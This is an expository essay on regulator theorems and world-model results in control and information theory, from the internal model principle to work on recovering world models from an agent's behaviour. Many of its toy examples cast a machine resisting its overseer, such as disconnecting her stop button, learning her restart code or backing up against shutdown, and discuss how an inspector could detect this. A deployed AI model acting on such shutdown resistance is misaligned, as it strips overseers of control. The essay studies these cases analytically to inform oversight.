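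Thobani thinks the definition is still too easy to satisfy. One of his counterexamples is a bicycle with front suspension. The source is the terrain under the front wheel, the controller is the spring, and the outcome is good whenever the bicycle is level. Each terrain height gives the spring a different length. Thobani also stipulates that each change in height is half the previous one, until the changes drop below 0.1 and the ground becomes flat. The bicycle then ends up level, and all four assumptions hold.

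Thobani denies that the spring models the ground. The spring's length matches the terrain only as a by-product of the ground pressing on it, and the spring makes no use of that match. A model should also be able to stand in for a thing that is out of reach, but the spring can't run offline because its length reflects only the terrain at that moment.

A defender might add a condition that the source must not affect the controller while the outcome is good. Thobani replies with the example of a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it flings the rock up the beach and out of reach. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Later waves don't affect the rock, but its decay serves as a clock, and the time and the rock's position together are enough to work out the height of every later wave. The rock's states can be sorted into two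 groups that alternate in step with the waves. Thobani argues that using the rock as a model would require an endless list of which states belong to which group. With waves this regular, a short rule based on whether the number of waves so far is odd or even would be enough, but a person would have to apply it.

In Thobani's view, a genuine model makes predictions that the agent can use to succeed at its task. The memory in the cart's controller comes closer to this than the spring or the rock. Without the memory, the cart ends up 4 cm from the mark, whereas the road would flatten out whatever the spring did. The memory also passes a modest offline test. If the sensor fails after the cart has settled and reads zero from then on, the controller keeps pushing back with −2 and the cart stays on the mark for as long as the push lasts. The only prediction we can read into the memory is that the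 push will continue unchanged, but the controller's success depends on that prediction.

Harwood accepts the proof but raises a related objection about causation. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, match each other state for state, so by this definition each models the other. Yet if someone moves the hands of the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running as before. The clocks are only correlated, whereas one would expect an agent's world model to change when the world does. The cart's memory does change when the push changes, but only through an error, and so only while the cart is outside the good set to which the theorem applies.

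Harwood also objects that the theorem is deterministic. A controller that runs on its own according to a fixed rule cannot stay matched to a random source. The theorem also doesn't require the controller to act on anything. The rock doesn't affect the waves, and the clocks don't affect each other, so a theorem that is supposed to be about successful control also covers systems that don't control anything.

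### The controller's state as a belief

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually use "internal model" to mean a set of beliefs that observations revise. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) connect this to the control-theory meaning in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. They interpret each state of the controller as a belief that the world is in one of the states compatible with that controller state. These beliefs list possibilities without giving them probabilities. In the example with alternating pushes, v = 2 is interpreted as the belief "the push is now 2". A second later, the memory has moved to −2 and the belief has correctly changed to "the push is now −2".

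Baltieri and colleagues prove that beliefs read off in this way always change consistently with Bayesian filtering, a procedure for tracking something hidden that changes over time. A filter normally forecasts the next state and then corrects the forecast using a new observation. The controller in the theorem only forecasts, because it runs on its own while the error is zero and its observations don't affect its beliefs. They conclude that filtering is the more general notion of a model, with the internal model principle as a rather simple special case.

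Their definition is also looser than Wonham's, since many states of the world may share one state of the model. A controller that never leaves a single state therefore qualifies, with the belief that any state in the good set is possible. The constant regulator of the 1970 theorem is such a controller, and only a condition like detectability excludes it.

Baltieri and colleagues also criticize the principle's assumptions. From regulation and error feedback alone, they derive a model of the entire setup, including the plant and the controller itself. To get a model of the source, they must also assume that each state of the source goes with exactly one state of everything else, an assumption they find hard to motivate. They observe that many controllers violate the error-feedback assumption. If there is noise and the target is a range instead of a point, the controller has to keep reacting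 inside the range to stay there. Most real thermostats work this way, and so would most machines that people try to interfere with.

Interpreting a controller as having beliefs does not determine what those beliefs are about, because the same controller can have many consistent interpretations. For example, a memory that holds 2 fits "she is leaning on the cart" and "the floor slopes" equally well. Wonham once called the environment in the theorem a "convenient fiction" for specifying which disturbances the controller must handle.

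### Interference with and without a pattern

Suppose the person at the cart is an interferer who wants it off its mark. If her pushes follow a fixed pattern, a controller that cancels them perfectly, and would do so for any push of the same type, must contain a copy of the pattern. An inspector can look for this copy. For example, a controller that perfectly cancels a disturbance with a daily cycle, whatever its strength, should have something inside it with a daily cycle. But the copy covers only the timing and size of her pushes, not what she observes or wants.

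Merely keeping the error within bounds requires no copy. Under the rule u = −0.5x, a cart within 4 cm of its mark stays within 4 cm if each push moves it at most 2 cm, because the rule halves the error to at most 2 cm and the push adds at most 2 cm more. The rule u = −x lowers the limit to 2 cm. Neither rule has a memory, and both limits hold whether the interferer follows a timetable, picks her moments at random or tries to do as much damage as possible. In practice, machines that resist interference would seldom need the error to be exactly zero.

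A copy of the disturbance can also make control worse. Suppose the controller with the alternating memory has settled on the mark, and the interferer breaks her rhythm once by pushing the same way two seconds running. The memory now adds to her pushes instead of cancelling them. The cart jumps 4 cm, and for ten seconds it is further from the mark than it would have been with no memory. Sepulchre and colleagues regard this kind of fragility as the main bottleneck of the theory. Integral control needs no calibration because a constant has no parameters to match, but a copy of any richer pattern must match its frequency or some other parameter exactly. In a variable environment there may be no true value to match. Controllers can adjust their parameters as they go, though Sepulchre and colleagues warn that such adaptation has historically made them less robust. The researchers suggest regulating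 discrete events, such as the moments at which a pendulum passes its lowest point, and letting the motion in between vary, but they concede that no theory of this exists yet.

If she tosses a coin each second to decide whether to push or pull by 2, there is no pattern to copy. The controller must choose u before the coin lands, so the average size of the next error is at least 2 cm for any u. The rule u = −x achieves this minimum. A detailed model of the interferer could not improve on it unless the model predicted the coin, although a controller that saw her hand move in time could do better.

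The principle also assumes that the controller does not affect the source. Wonham compares the source to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience". An interferer who adjusts her push according to the cart's position violates this assumption. Suppose she wants the cart at 4 cm, and each second she increases her push by a tenth of the remaining distance. She is then using integral control too. Against the controller with the memory w, the cart settles at 2 cm, halfway between the two targets, while her push and the controller's both grow by 0.2 every second until one of them can push no harder.

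A second memory, for how fast her push grows, would bring the cart back to the mark as long as the motor could keep up. While the cart stays there, it is always 4 cm from her target, so her push grows by 0.4 every second. The second memory only has to store that growth rate, which would be the same if she had no target and just pushed 0.4 harder every second.

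## How much information a regulator must take in and keep

The cart's controller could push by any amount, but most regulators have a limited set of responses. In Ashby's table game, R has three replies to D's three moves and can always get an *a*. Without γ, R can still answer 1 with β and 2 with α, but when D plays 3 it has to accept a *b* or a *c*. Knowing more about D would not help, because neither remaining reply to 3 produces an *a*.

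Ashby called the general principle the law of requisite variety. It applies when, for any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, as in each column of the table. To hold the outcome at one value, a regulator then needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. If it has fewer, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Without γ, R has two responses to three disturbances, so there must be at least 3/2 outcomes, which means at least two.

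Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a more general version:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, the logarithm of the number of different values, so the division becomes a subtraction. E is the outcome. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, as a tortoise's shell does. People often leave out K and state the law as requiring a controller to have at least as much variety as its disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects that version and gives the counterexample of a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet can usually find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment with these two actions.

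The law requires only that R have enough different responses available. An R that chose among α, β and γ by rolling a die would meet that requirement, but it would win only a third of its games. The number of available responses doesn't depend on whether R knows anything about D, so the counting argument doesn't support describing the law in terms of models. Principia Cybernetica Web also describes it that way, on the grounds that a controller can control something only if it has enough variety to represent it.

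### One bit for one bit

To win every game, R also has to match its replies to D's moves, and for that it needs information. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out a lower limit on how much. Lloyd had already published a version of the result in 1989. As Touchette and Lloyd showed in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000),

ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind policy) + I(X;A)

X is the state of the system before the regulator acts, A is the regulator's action, and X′ is the state afterwards, which serves as the outcome.

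- **ΔH** is H(X) − H(X′), the number of bits of uncertainty about the state that disappear.
- **I(X;A)** is the mutual information between state and action, or how much one could learn about the state by watching what the regulator did.
- **ΔH(best blind policy)** is the largest reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any starting probabilities. A blind policy is one whose action is statistically independent of the state. It may always do the same thing, or it may toss a coin.

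Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones illustrate the two terms on the right. Let X be the sound in the room and X′ the sound that reaches the eardrum. Earplugs remove much of the variation without taking in any information about the sound, so their effect belongs to the blind term. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy of it. That copy shares much information with the original and lets the headphones remove more variation than their padding could alone. They can also selectively let voices through, which earplugs can't.

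Some controllers reach the limit exactly. The main example in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* is a state that is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, a controller without a sensor can't reduce the uncertainty, because they remain equally likely after a flip. A controller with a perfect sensor flips only the 1s, so the state always ends at 0. It takes in one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong one time in a hundred, the controller takes in 0.919 bits and removes the same amount.

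The proof in that paper is short. Take a policy that observes the state, and consider only the occasions on which it took one particular action, *a*. On those occasions it did exactly what a blind policy that always does *a* would have done, starting from whichever states led to *a*. Write B for the best blind reduction. No blind policy can exceed it, so

H(X|a) − H(X′|a) ≤ B

Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B. Learning which action the regulator took can't, on average, make anyone less certain about the final state, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|A). It follows that H(X′) ≥ H(X|A) − B, and therefore

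H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B

The left side is ΔH, and H(X) − H(X|A) is the definition of I(X;A).

The proof in the 2000 paper instead used physics, treating the regulator, the system and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. It compared the regulator to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules using information about how they move. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a broad class of cost functions.

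### A guessing game

A small game illustrates what the inequality does and doesn't guarantee. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, each equally likely, and a player enters a string of her own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to minimize the output's entropy.

If she can't see any of the secret string, the best she can do is enter any fixed string other than 00000, such as 11111. If she can see the first few digits, she copies them and fills in the rest with 1s.

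| Digits she sees | Entropy of the output (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

The last digit removes 2.83 bits of entropy, although it supplies only one bit of information. The inequality allows this because it limits the total reduction in entropy, not the reduction from each additional bit.

Information also does not guarantee success. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each never matches the secret string. Her action carries five bits of information about the string, but the output keeps its full five bits of entropy, slightly more than if she had played without seeing the digits.

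Suppose an inspector sees only the outputs and wants to know how much the player can see. Blind play removes only 0.06 bits when the starting distribution is uniform, but the blind term in the inequality is the maximum over all starting distributions, which here is 1 bit. Blind play reaches that maximum when the secret string is either 00000 or 11111 with equal chances, because a player who always enters 11111 then gets 00000 every time. A player who sees four digits removes 2.17 bits, so the inspector can conclude only that she has at least 1.17 bits of information, although she has four.

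In *Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, the inspector can change the starting distribution so that the computer picks only strings that end in 1. The player then always guesses right and reduces the entropy from four bits to zero, which proves that she has at least three bits. A well-chosen test can therefore reveal much more than watching ordinary play.

The inequality holds only if the blind policy is allowed any starting distribution. Suppose that after a wrong guess the computer outputs a random string other than 00000, and that the secret string is equally likely to be 01111 or 11111. A player who sees the first digit always gets 00000, which reduces the entropy from one bit to zero. The best blind player guesses right half the time, and her output has 3.48 bits of entropy, so one bit of information has made a difference of 3.48 bits. But a blind player who starts with a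 known string can keep the entropy at zero, so the blind term is zero and the sighted player's reduction of one bit is within the limit. Touchette and Lloyd describe feedback control as "essentially a zero sum game" in which each bit of information gives at most one bit of extra reduction, which is right only when the blind policy can have any starting distribution.

### Eight interventions

Suppose an overseer sets a dial on a machine to one of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7 and equally likely, and the machine is built to bring it back to 0. The dial is circular, so 0 comes after 7. If she sets it to x and the machine turns it back by a clicks, it ends at

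x′ = x − a (modulo 8)

For each setting, only one number of clicks returns the dial to 0. If a blind machine always turned the dial back three clicks, for example, the final position would still be equally likely to be any of the eight. Turning the dial by a fixed amount rearranges the positions without merging any of them, so a blind policy can't reduce the entropy from any starting distribution, and the blind term is zero. Returning the dial to 0 every time removes three bits, and the machine can do it only if its action carries three bits about her setting, which is the setting's full entropy.

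If its sensor shows only whether the dial is at 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 or 6–7, the machine gets two bits of information. It can turn the dial back by 0, 2, 4 or 6 clicks, which leaves it at 0 or 1, with one bit of entropy remaining. The law of requisite variety gives the same result by counting, since four responses to eight disturbances leave at least two outcomes. But the law and the inequality give different limits for a machine that turns the dial by a random number of clicks. That machine has all eight responses but no information about the dial, so all three bits remain.

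If the machine also has a latch that holds the dial at 0 however hard the overseer turns it, a single action blocks all eight interventions. The best blind reduction rises to three bits, so the machine needs no information. An inspector who found the dial at 0 every morning could not infer that the machine had observed anything unless she had ruled out a latch. The theorem lets her infer from the machine's performance that it had information only if she knows what it could have done blind, which may be hard to establish for a real machine with many possible actions.

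Even when the machine takes in three bits, they are about the dial. The inequality contains only the probabilities of the settings and the actions, so the bits would be the same if a child or a random number generator had turned the dial. The machine's actions can even carry information about the overseer's reasons without the machine representing those reasons. Suppose she has eight worries about the machine and chooses a different setting for each. The number of clicks then carries three bits about her worry and matches it perfectly, though the machine only read the dial. Anything else that determined the setting would match the machine's action equally well.

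The machine doesn't have to store the three bits, either. It can use a sensor that detects only whether the dial is at 0, and turn the dial back one click at a time until it is. The number of clicks reveals her setting exactly, but the machine never records it. Touchette and Lloyd's basic theorem treats the whole correction as a single action. For regulation over time, they use a version that takes the controller's past states as given and counts only the new information at each step.

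A regulator of some systems, such as chaotic ones, must keep taking in information even when nobody interferes. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow, and so does uncertainty about the state, measured as entropy. If entropy grows by at least one bit per step under every available action, the regulator must take in at least one bit per step to keep it from rising. Touchette and Lloyd apply this reasoning to the logistic map, a one-line equation that is a standard example of chaos.

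Entropy remains a poor measure of success for a machine that resists people. Suppose an overseer switches the machine off every evening, and it can restart only by entering a four-digit code that she picks at random each day. If the machine guesses, it restarts about once in 10,000 days. Whether it is running in the morning then has only 0.0015 bits of entropy, because it is almost always off. If it learns the code each day, it will always be running, but this lowers the entropy by only 0.0015 bits. Entering the right code every day requires the machine's action to carry 13.3 bits of information about the code. An inspector who looked only at the entropy of the outcome would therefore have almost no reason to suspect that the machine knew the code.

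### Which information matters

An observation usually contains far more than a regulator can use, such as the details of the overseer's coat in the corridor camera's footage. A regulator that maximizes expected utility needs to respond only to the posterior, but Wentworth's first repair left open whether the same is true of one that minimizes entropy.

Harwood settled this with a simple proof in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). Suppose that on seeing one piece of footage the machine sometimes disconnects the stop button and sometimes leaves it connected. The distribution of outcomes over all days is then a weighted average of the distribution the machine would get if it always disconnected the button on seeing that footage and the one it would get if it never did, with its behavior on all other footage unchanged. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average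 of the entropies of the distributions being mixed. The mixture therefore can't have lower entropy than both, and it can match the lower one only if the two distributions are identical. Since each of the two distributions already covers all days, the proof doesn't need to account separately for how one day's action affects the value of another's.

The same reasoning applies to two pieces of footage that differ only in the color of the coat. If both lead to the same posterior, responding differently to red and blue has the same effect on the outcomes as choosing between the responses at random. A machine that minimizes entropy and has no needless variation will therefore respond to both in the same way. The theorem holds even when the footage leaves the state uncertain and when chance affects the outcome for a fixed state and action. It also doesn't require Conant and Ashby's assumption that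 all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

Harwood stresses that this result, like Wentworth's, describes the regulator's behavior and does not determine its internal structure. A critic in the comments brought up room thermostats and asked for a practical example. Harwood answered that the setup is a toy model, which he studies for what it might reveal about agents in general rather than to improve thermostats.

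### Information that has to wait

None of these results requires a regulator to store anything, but Wentworth's main theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* does. It adds a delay between observing and acting, during which the regulator doesn't yet know what it will have to decide.

Suppose a machine observes its overseer in the morning and decides in the evening whether to back up its work. If she switches the machine off overnight, any work without a backup is lost. The work is worth 1, and the backup has a price between 0 and 1 that the machine learns only in the evening. Backing up is worthwhile on average if the probability that she switches the machine off exceeds the price.

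In Wentworth's notation, X is what the machine observes in the morning, S is whether she will switch it off, M is what the machine keeps in memory, and Y is the information it gets later, which here is the price. The machine chooses its action using only M and Y, because it no longer has the morning's footage.

Let the footage lead to one of three posteriors, so that the probability of a switch-off is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

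| Probability of a switch-off | Price 0.5 | Price 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no backup | no backup |
| 0.6 | backup | no backup |
| 0.9 | backup | backup |

If the price is always 0.5, the machine can treat 0.6 and 0.9 alike. Its memory needs only two values, which can stand for "back up tonight" and "don't", so it can store the decision without the probability. If the price may also be 0.75, all three rows differ, and the memory must distinguish all three cases.

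Wentworth proves that, in general, two observations leave the same memory exactly when they lead to the same posterior. The proof assumes that the set of later problems is rich enough and that the memory holds the least information that still allows optimal decisions.

The proof has two directions. First take two observations with the same posterior. Whatever Y turns out to be, the machine faces the same odds after either of them, so the same plan is best for both. Remembering which one occurred would use memory for nothing, and a minimal memory doesn't distinguish them. Now take two observations with different posteriors. "Rich enough" means that for any such pair there is some value of Y at which the best actions differ. If both observations left the same memory, the machine would act the same way at that value of Y, and it would be wrong after at least one of them. An optimal machine therefore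 has to keep them apart. (Wentworth assumes that there is only one optimal plan for each observation. This simplifies the proof, and he argues that the result holds without it.)

The theorem depends on four conditions, and the backup example shows what a machine could do if any one of them failed.

| Condition | What the machine could do without it |
|---|---|
| It makes optimal decisions | Treat 0.6 and 0.9 alike and accept an occasional mistake |
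| Information arrives in stages | Decide on the spot and keep nothing |
| Memory is costly, so it keeps as little as possible | Keep all the footage and never condense it |
| The later problems are rich enough | Keep a decision, or a few coarse categories |

This is a much more demanding sense of "model" than Conant and Ashby's, because a constant qualifies only if every observation leads to the same posterior. But the memory need not contain the posterior as a number. The machine could store a red, yellow or green flag, with the flags corresponding one to one with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. According to one reply to Wentworth's post, the posterior is therefore in the regulator as a whole. Very different systems can lead to the same optimal memory, and one can recover the posterior only by combining the memory with the plans that go with it. With two prices, even that gives only a range, since a machine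 that backs up at 0.5 and declines at 0.75 would behave the same way whether the probability was 0.6 or 0.7. More prices would narrow the range.

### How far the conditions hold

No real machine meets all four conditions exactly, and the conclusion can weaken quickly as a machine departs from optimality. Suppose the three posteriors are equally common and the price is 0.75 on one evening in a hundred. A machine that treats 0.6 and 0.9 alike then loses 0.15 on about one evening in three hundred, or 0.0005 per evening on average. Anyone measuring its performance would probably miss so small a loss, yet the machine has dropped a distinction that the theorem requires an optimal machine to keep. This is why theorems that assume low regret instead of optimality are more useful for real agents.

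The memory condition can also fail when a machine has enough storage to keep the entire recording. The recording contains everything needed to work out the posterior, but so does the corridor, and it would be odd to call either of them a model of what the overseer will do. Wentworth's theorem relies heavily on memory being scarce, because scarcity forces the machine to throw away everything except what bears on S.

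It can also be useful for a machine to keep more than the minimum. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that a regulator usually has only estimates of how its inputs behave, and that a memory fitted exactly to those estimates would not allow for cases the estimates missed. In the backup example, a machine designed only for a price of 0.5 would have discarded the distinction it would need on the first evening the price was 0.75.

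Other commenters thought the theorem explained why neural networks build models. In their reading, X is the training data and M is the set of trained weights. Y is the new input the network receives later, which prevents it from relying on memorized answers. One of them concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. Wentworth agreed with the outline but said that applying the theorem to any particular network would require carefully matching its parts to the variables.

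The same commenter conceded that a training set might not be varied enough to meet the fourth condition, and suggested that the network would then store whatever information had mattered to its performance so far. This weaker claim is more plausible and more useful for thinking about overseers. Whether a network stores anything about them would depend on whether its training included problems in which the overseers' future actions affected which action was best.

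*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* raises a different objection, that a regulator needs to model only the utility of its options. An agent that can estimate how well each policy will turn out can choose a good one without a separate model of the environment. The backup machine needs to know whether backing up is worthwhile, and the probability of a switch-off matters only because it helps answer that. In what appears to be his reply, Wentworth "at least somewhat" accepts the criticism, even of his own theorem. But the objection is compatible with the theorem. Evaluating each option is enough for one known problem, but when the problem could be any of a great many, remembering the right evaluations for all of them takes as much information as remembering the posterior.

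This suggests that machines with many uses for the same information have more reason to keep it in a general form. One commenter asked whether an agent that seeks power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, would have to model the world for this reason. Wentworth replied that he expected such a theorem to hold, but nobody in the discussion proved one.

Another commenter proposed using the theorem to guide inspection. If a regulator has to carry information from one time to another, an inspector could find the part of its internal state that persists between them and check what that part distinguishes. For the backup machine, the inspector would show it footage from many mornings and see which mornings left the same memory. If the memory varied with how likely the overseer was to switch the machine off, but not with the overseer's coat, that would be good evidence of a stored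 posterior. This method would find nothing in a machine that acts immediately, because such a machine has no interval over which to store information.

The later problems also determine what the posterior is about. If the machine only has to decide whether to back up, it only needs the chance of a switch-off, and two mornings with the same chance can leave the same memory even if the overseer has different reasons. If the machine can also offer to run at half power, her reasons matter, because the offer may persuade her to leave it on if she wants to save electricity but won't if she is worried about what the machine is doing. Two mornings with the same chance of a switch-off may then require different actions in the evening, so a machine that met Wentworth's conditions would have to remember which reason was more likely.

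## World models that can be recovered from an agent's behavior

Wentworth's two-stage theorem applies only to a machine that decides optimally and keeps as little in memory as it can. Newer theorems concern behavior instead of memory, and most allow for imperfect agents. They address whether an outsider could use an agent's policy to work out the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For example, there might be a 20% chance that the overseer reconnects the stop button after the machine disconnects it. If an outsider can work out such numbers from the policy alone, the agent contains a world model in the sense these theorems use, no matter where in the machine the information is stored.

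### Agents that cope with changes to their environment

Richens and Everitt began this line of work in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), which studies agents that keep making good decisions after somebody changes the environment. They measured performance by regret, the difference between the expected value of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy. They proved that if regret stays low across a large enough set of changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so one can use it to predict what will happen if somebody sets one of them directly.

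The machine that decides each evening whether to back up its work illustrates the proof. If backing up reduces its payoff by 0.5, it should do so when the chance of a switch-off is above 0.5. The overseer switches it off on an unknown fraction p of nights. An experimenter now installs a device that switches the machine off with probability q and otherwise leaves the decision to the overseer, and tells the machine the value of q. The chance of a switch-off becomes q + (1 − q)p. The experimenter raises q from zero, and the machine starts backing up at q = 0.375. If the machine is optimal, the chance of a switch-off at that point must be 0.5, which gives p = 0.2.

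If the machine's regret can be as high as 0.05, the chance at the switching point could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, and p anywhere from 0.12 to 0.28. Richens and Everitt show that when the regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it.

Interventions can also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose an entry in the maintenance log usually comes before a switch-off. The entry may prompt the overseer to switch the machine off, or she may write it because she has already decided to do so. The records from ordinary nights look the same either way. But if a stranger forges an entry, the machine should back up only if entries prompt her, so a machine that handles forgeries well must have the direction right.

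The theorem covers almost all decision tasks. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as a task in which a variable changes the spread of the outcomes but never their average. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment, which is a more serious limit for the question of resistance. Backing up meets this condition because it doesn't change what the overseer does, but disconnecting her button violates it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

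### Either-or goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions can change which state it is in. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also allow a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must either repair a broken machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

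The failure rate δ measures an agent's competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. The result assumes nothing else about how the agent works or was trained, except that it doesn't randomize.

To recover a probability, one gives the agent goals that force it to choose between two incompatible predictions. Suppose we want P, the chance that the overseer reconnects the button after the machine disconnects it. For some number k, the machine has to do one of the following:

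- Flash a green light, then disconnect the button 50 times and have her reconnect it at most k times.
- Flash a red light, then disconnect the button 50 times and have her reconnect it more than k times.

If she doesn't reconnect the button, the machine must reconnect it some other way before the next try. It can't change P, so only its choice of light color affects its chance of success. Red is usually the better choice when k is small, and the machine switches to green as k rises. If P is 0.2, an optimal machine still flashes red at k = 9, because she has a 56% chance of reconnecting the button more than 9 times. It flashes green at k = 10, because the chance of at most 10 is 58%. Dividing the 10 at which it switches by the 50 tries gives 0.2, which is P.

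A less competent machine may switch in a slightly different place. With δ = 0.3, it can choose the less likely branch as long as that branch's chance is at least 70% of the other's. It could therefore start flashing green at 9, 10 or 11, which gives an estimate between 0.18 and 0.22.

Richens and colleagues prove that, for every transition, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

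Fifty tries correspond to a depth of 101, because each try has two sub-goals and the light adds one more.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 881 | 0.005 |

The agent in the second row might reach only a tenth of the best achievable success rate, but its goals are so long that even this requires accurate probabilities. The bound is fairly loose. For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, it allows an error of 0.068, while the actual error in the example above is at most 0.02.

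This result avoids the main objection to the 1970 theorem, which is that it counts a constant regulator as a model. A machine that flashed green for every k would fail badly when k was small, unless she hardly ever reconnected the button.

### Rare interventions

In the third row of the table, the possible error of 0.015 is larger than the probability itself. Suppose P is now the chance that the overseer responds to a disconnected button by cutting the power, and that she does so one time in a hundred. An estimate of zero would be within the theorem's error bound, so the theorem does not guarantee that the machine has learned that she ever cuts the power.

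The chance that she never cuts the power in 50 tries is about 60%, so even an optimal machine flashes green at k = 0, as it would if she never cut it at all. With 50 tries, the procedure can't distinguish any probability below about 1.4% from zero. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that agents with finite goals or imperfect performance need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

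This limit comes partly from the particular goals in the proof. Suppose the environment also contains a fair coin, and the machine has to bet either that she will cut the power on the next try or that the coin will land heads seven times in a row. The chance of seven heads is 0.8%, so a machine with δ = 0.1 must bet on the power cut. If the coin has to land heads only six times, the chance is 1.6%, and the machine must bet on the coin. These two choices place P between about 0.7% and 1.7%, using goals far shorter than 101 sub-goals. A machine that did well on every goal 101 sub-goals deep would therefore know more about her than the formula guarantees. Few machines are likely to face goals like these, so whether a machine has learned about a rare intervention depends on whether the intervention affects its success at something it does well.

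### Agents with only immediate goals

The formula gives no useful bound at n = 1, and Richens and colleagues show that no other method could give one. They consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to land it in any given set of target states. For example, it might know that disconnecting the button makes the machine more likely to be running a second from now. The same policy is optimal whether the chances with and without disconnecting are 99% and 98% or 2% and 1%, so no procedure can put any limit on a transition probability by querying this agent. In the proof, they let all actions have the same effects, so that any policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

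Knowing which action is best in each state gives some information about the environment, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much. The paper considers an agent that maximizes a single state-dependent reward in an environment with N states and m actions. If every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely before the policy is observed, an optimal policy carries exactly N log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

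The proof uses a symmetry between policies. A deterministic policy assigns one of m actions to each of N states, so there are m^N policies. Swapping action labels in the states where two policies differ turns an environment where one is optimal into an environment where the other is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and exact ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to 1/m^N of them, which gives N log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

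With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The same environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so a policy that is optimal for one reward doesn't provide nearly enough information to determine them. The amount is the same for any non-constant reward and any planning horizon, even a single step if every state is a possible starting point. This is compatible with the result about immediate goals, because a policy can rule out most environments without limiting any one probability.

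The calculation also applies in the same way to constant policies. As with the permanently disconnected stop button, the bits depend on our knowing that the policy is optimal, and they may reflect what the machine's designer knew about the environment. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model would take. They cover only optimal agents that see the whole state and have no memory, and leave imperfect agents to future work.

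### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. They then queried the agents with either-or goals, using a simplified version of the procedure in the proof.

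With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. More experience also let the agents handle deeper goals. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%.

At every depth and every level of experience, the agents always failed at some goals. Their worst-case δ was therefore 1, so they did not meet the theorem's condition and it guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered good estimates because the agents did well on average. That result matters in practice, since a real machine is likely to have at least one goal at which it always fails.

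The experiment is weaker evidence that agents acquire models without anyone building them in, because these agents were built to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so recovering it did test the procedure, but the researchers knew there was a model to find. Raising the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only from 0.034 to 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

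### Shutdowns, changing tactics and hidden intentions

A human overseer can break each of the theorem's main assumptions about the environment. If she shuts the machine down permanently, it can no longer reach every state from every other state. If she changes tactics, the transition probabilities change. And the machine can't see her intentions, so it doesn't observe the full state.

**Permanent shutdown.** The either-or goals need many tries of the same transition, with a return to the starting state after each one. That is possible if she switches the machine off every evening and back on every morning. But if she shuts it down for good, there is only one try, which reveals only whether the shutdown is more likely than not.

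Some changes in her tactics can be made part of the state. If she always tries the button three times and then goes to the mains, the state can include the number of failed attempts, and the transition probabilities are fixed again. This doesn't work if she reads the machine's program and picks her countermeasures accordingly, because the transition probabilities then depend on the policy they are supposed to be recovered from.

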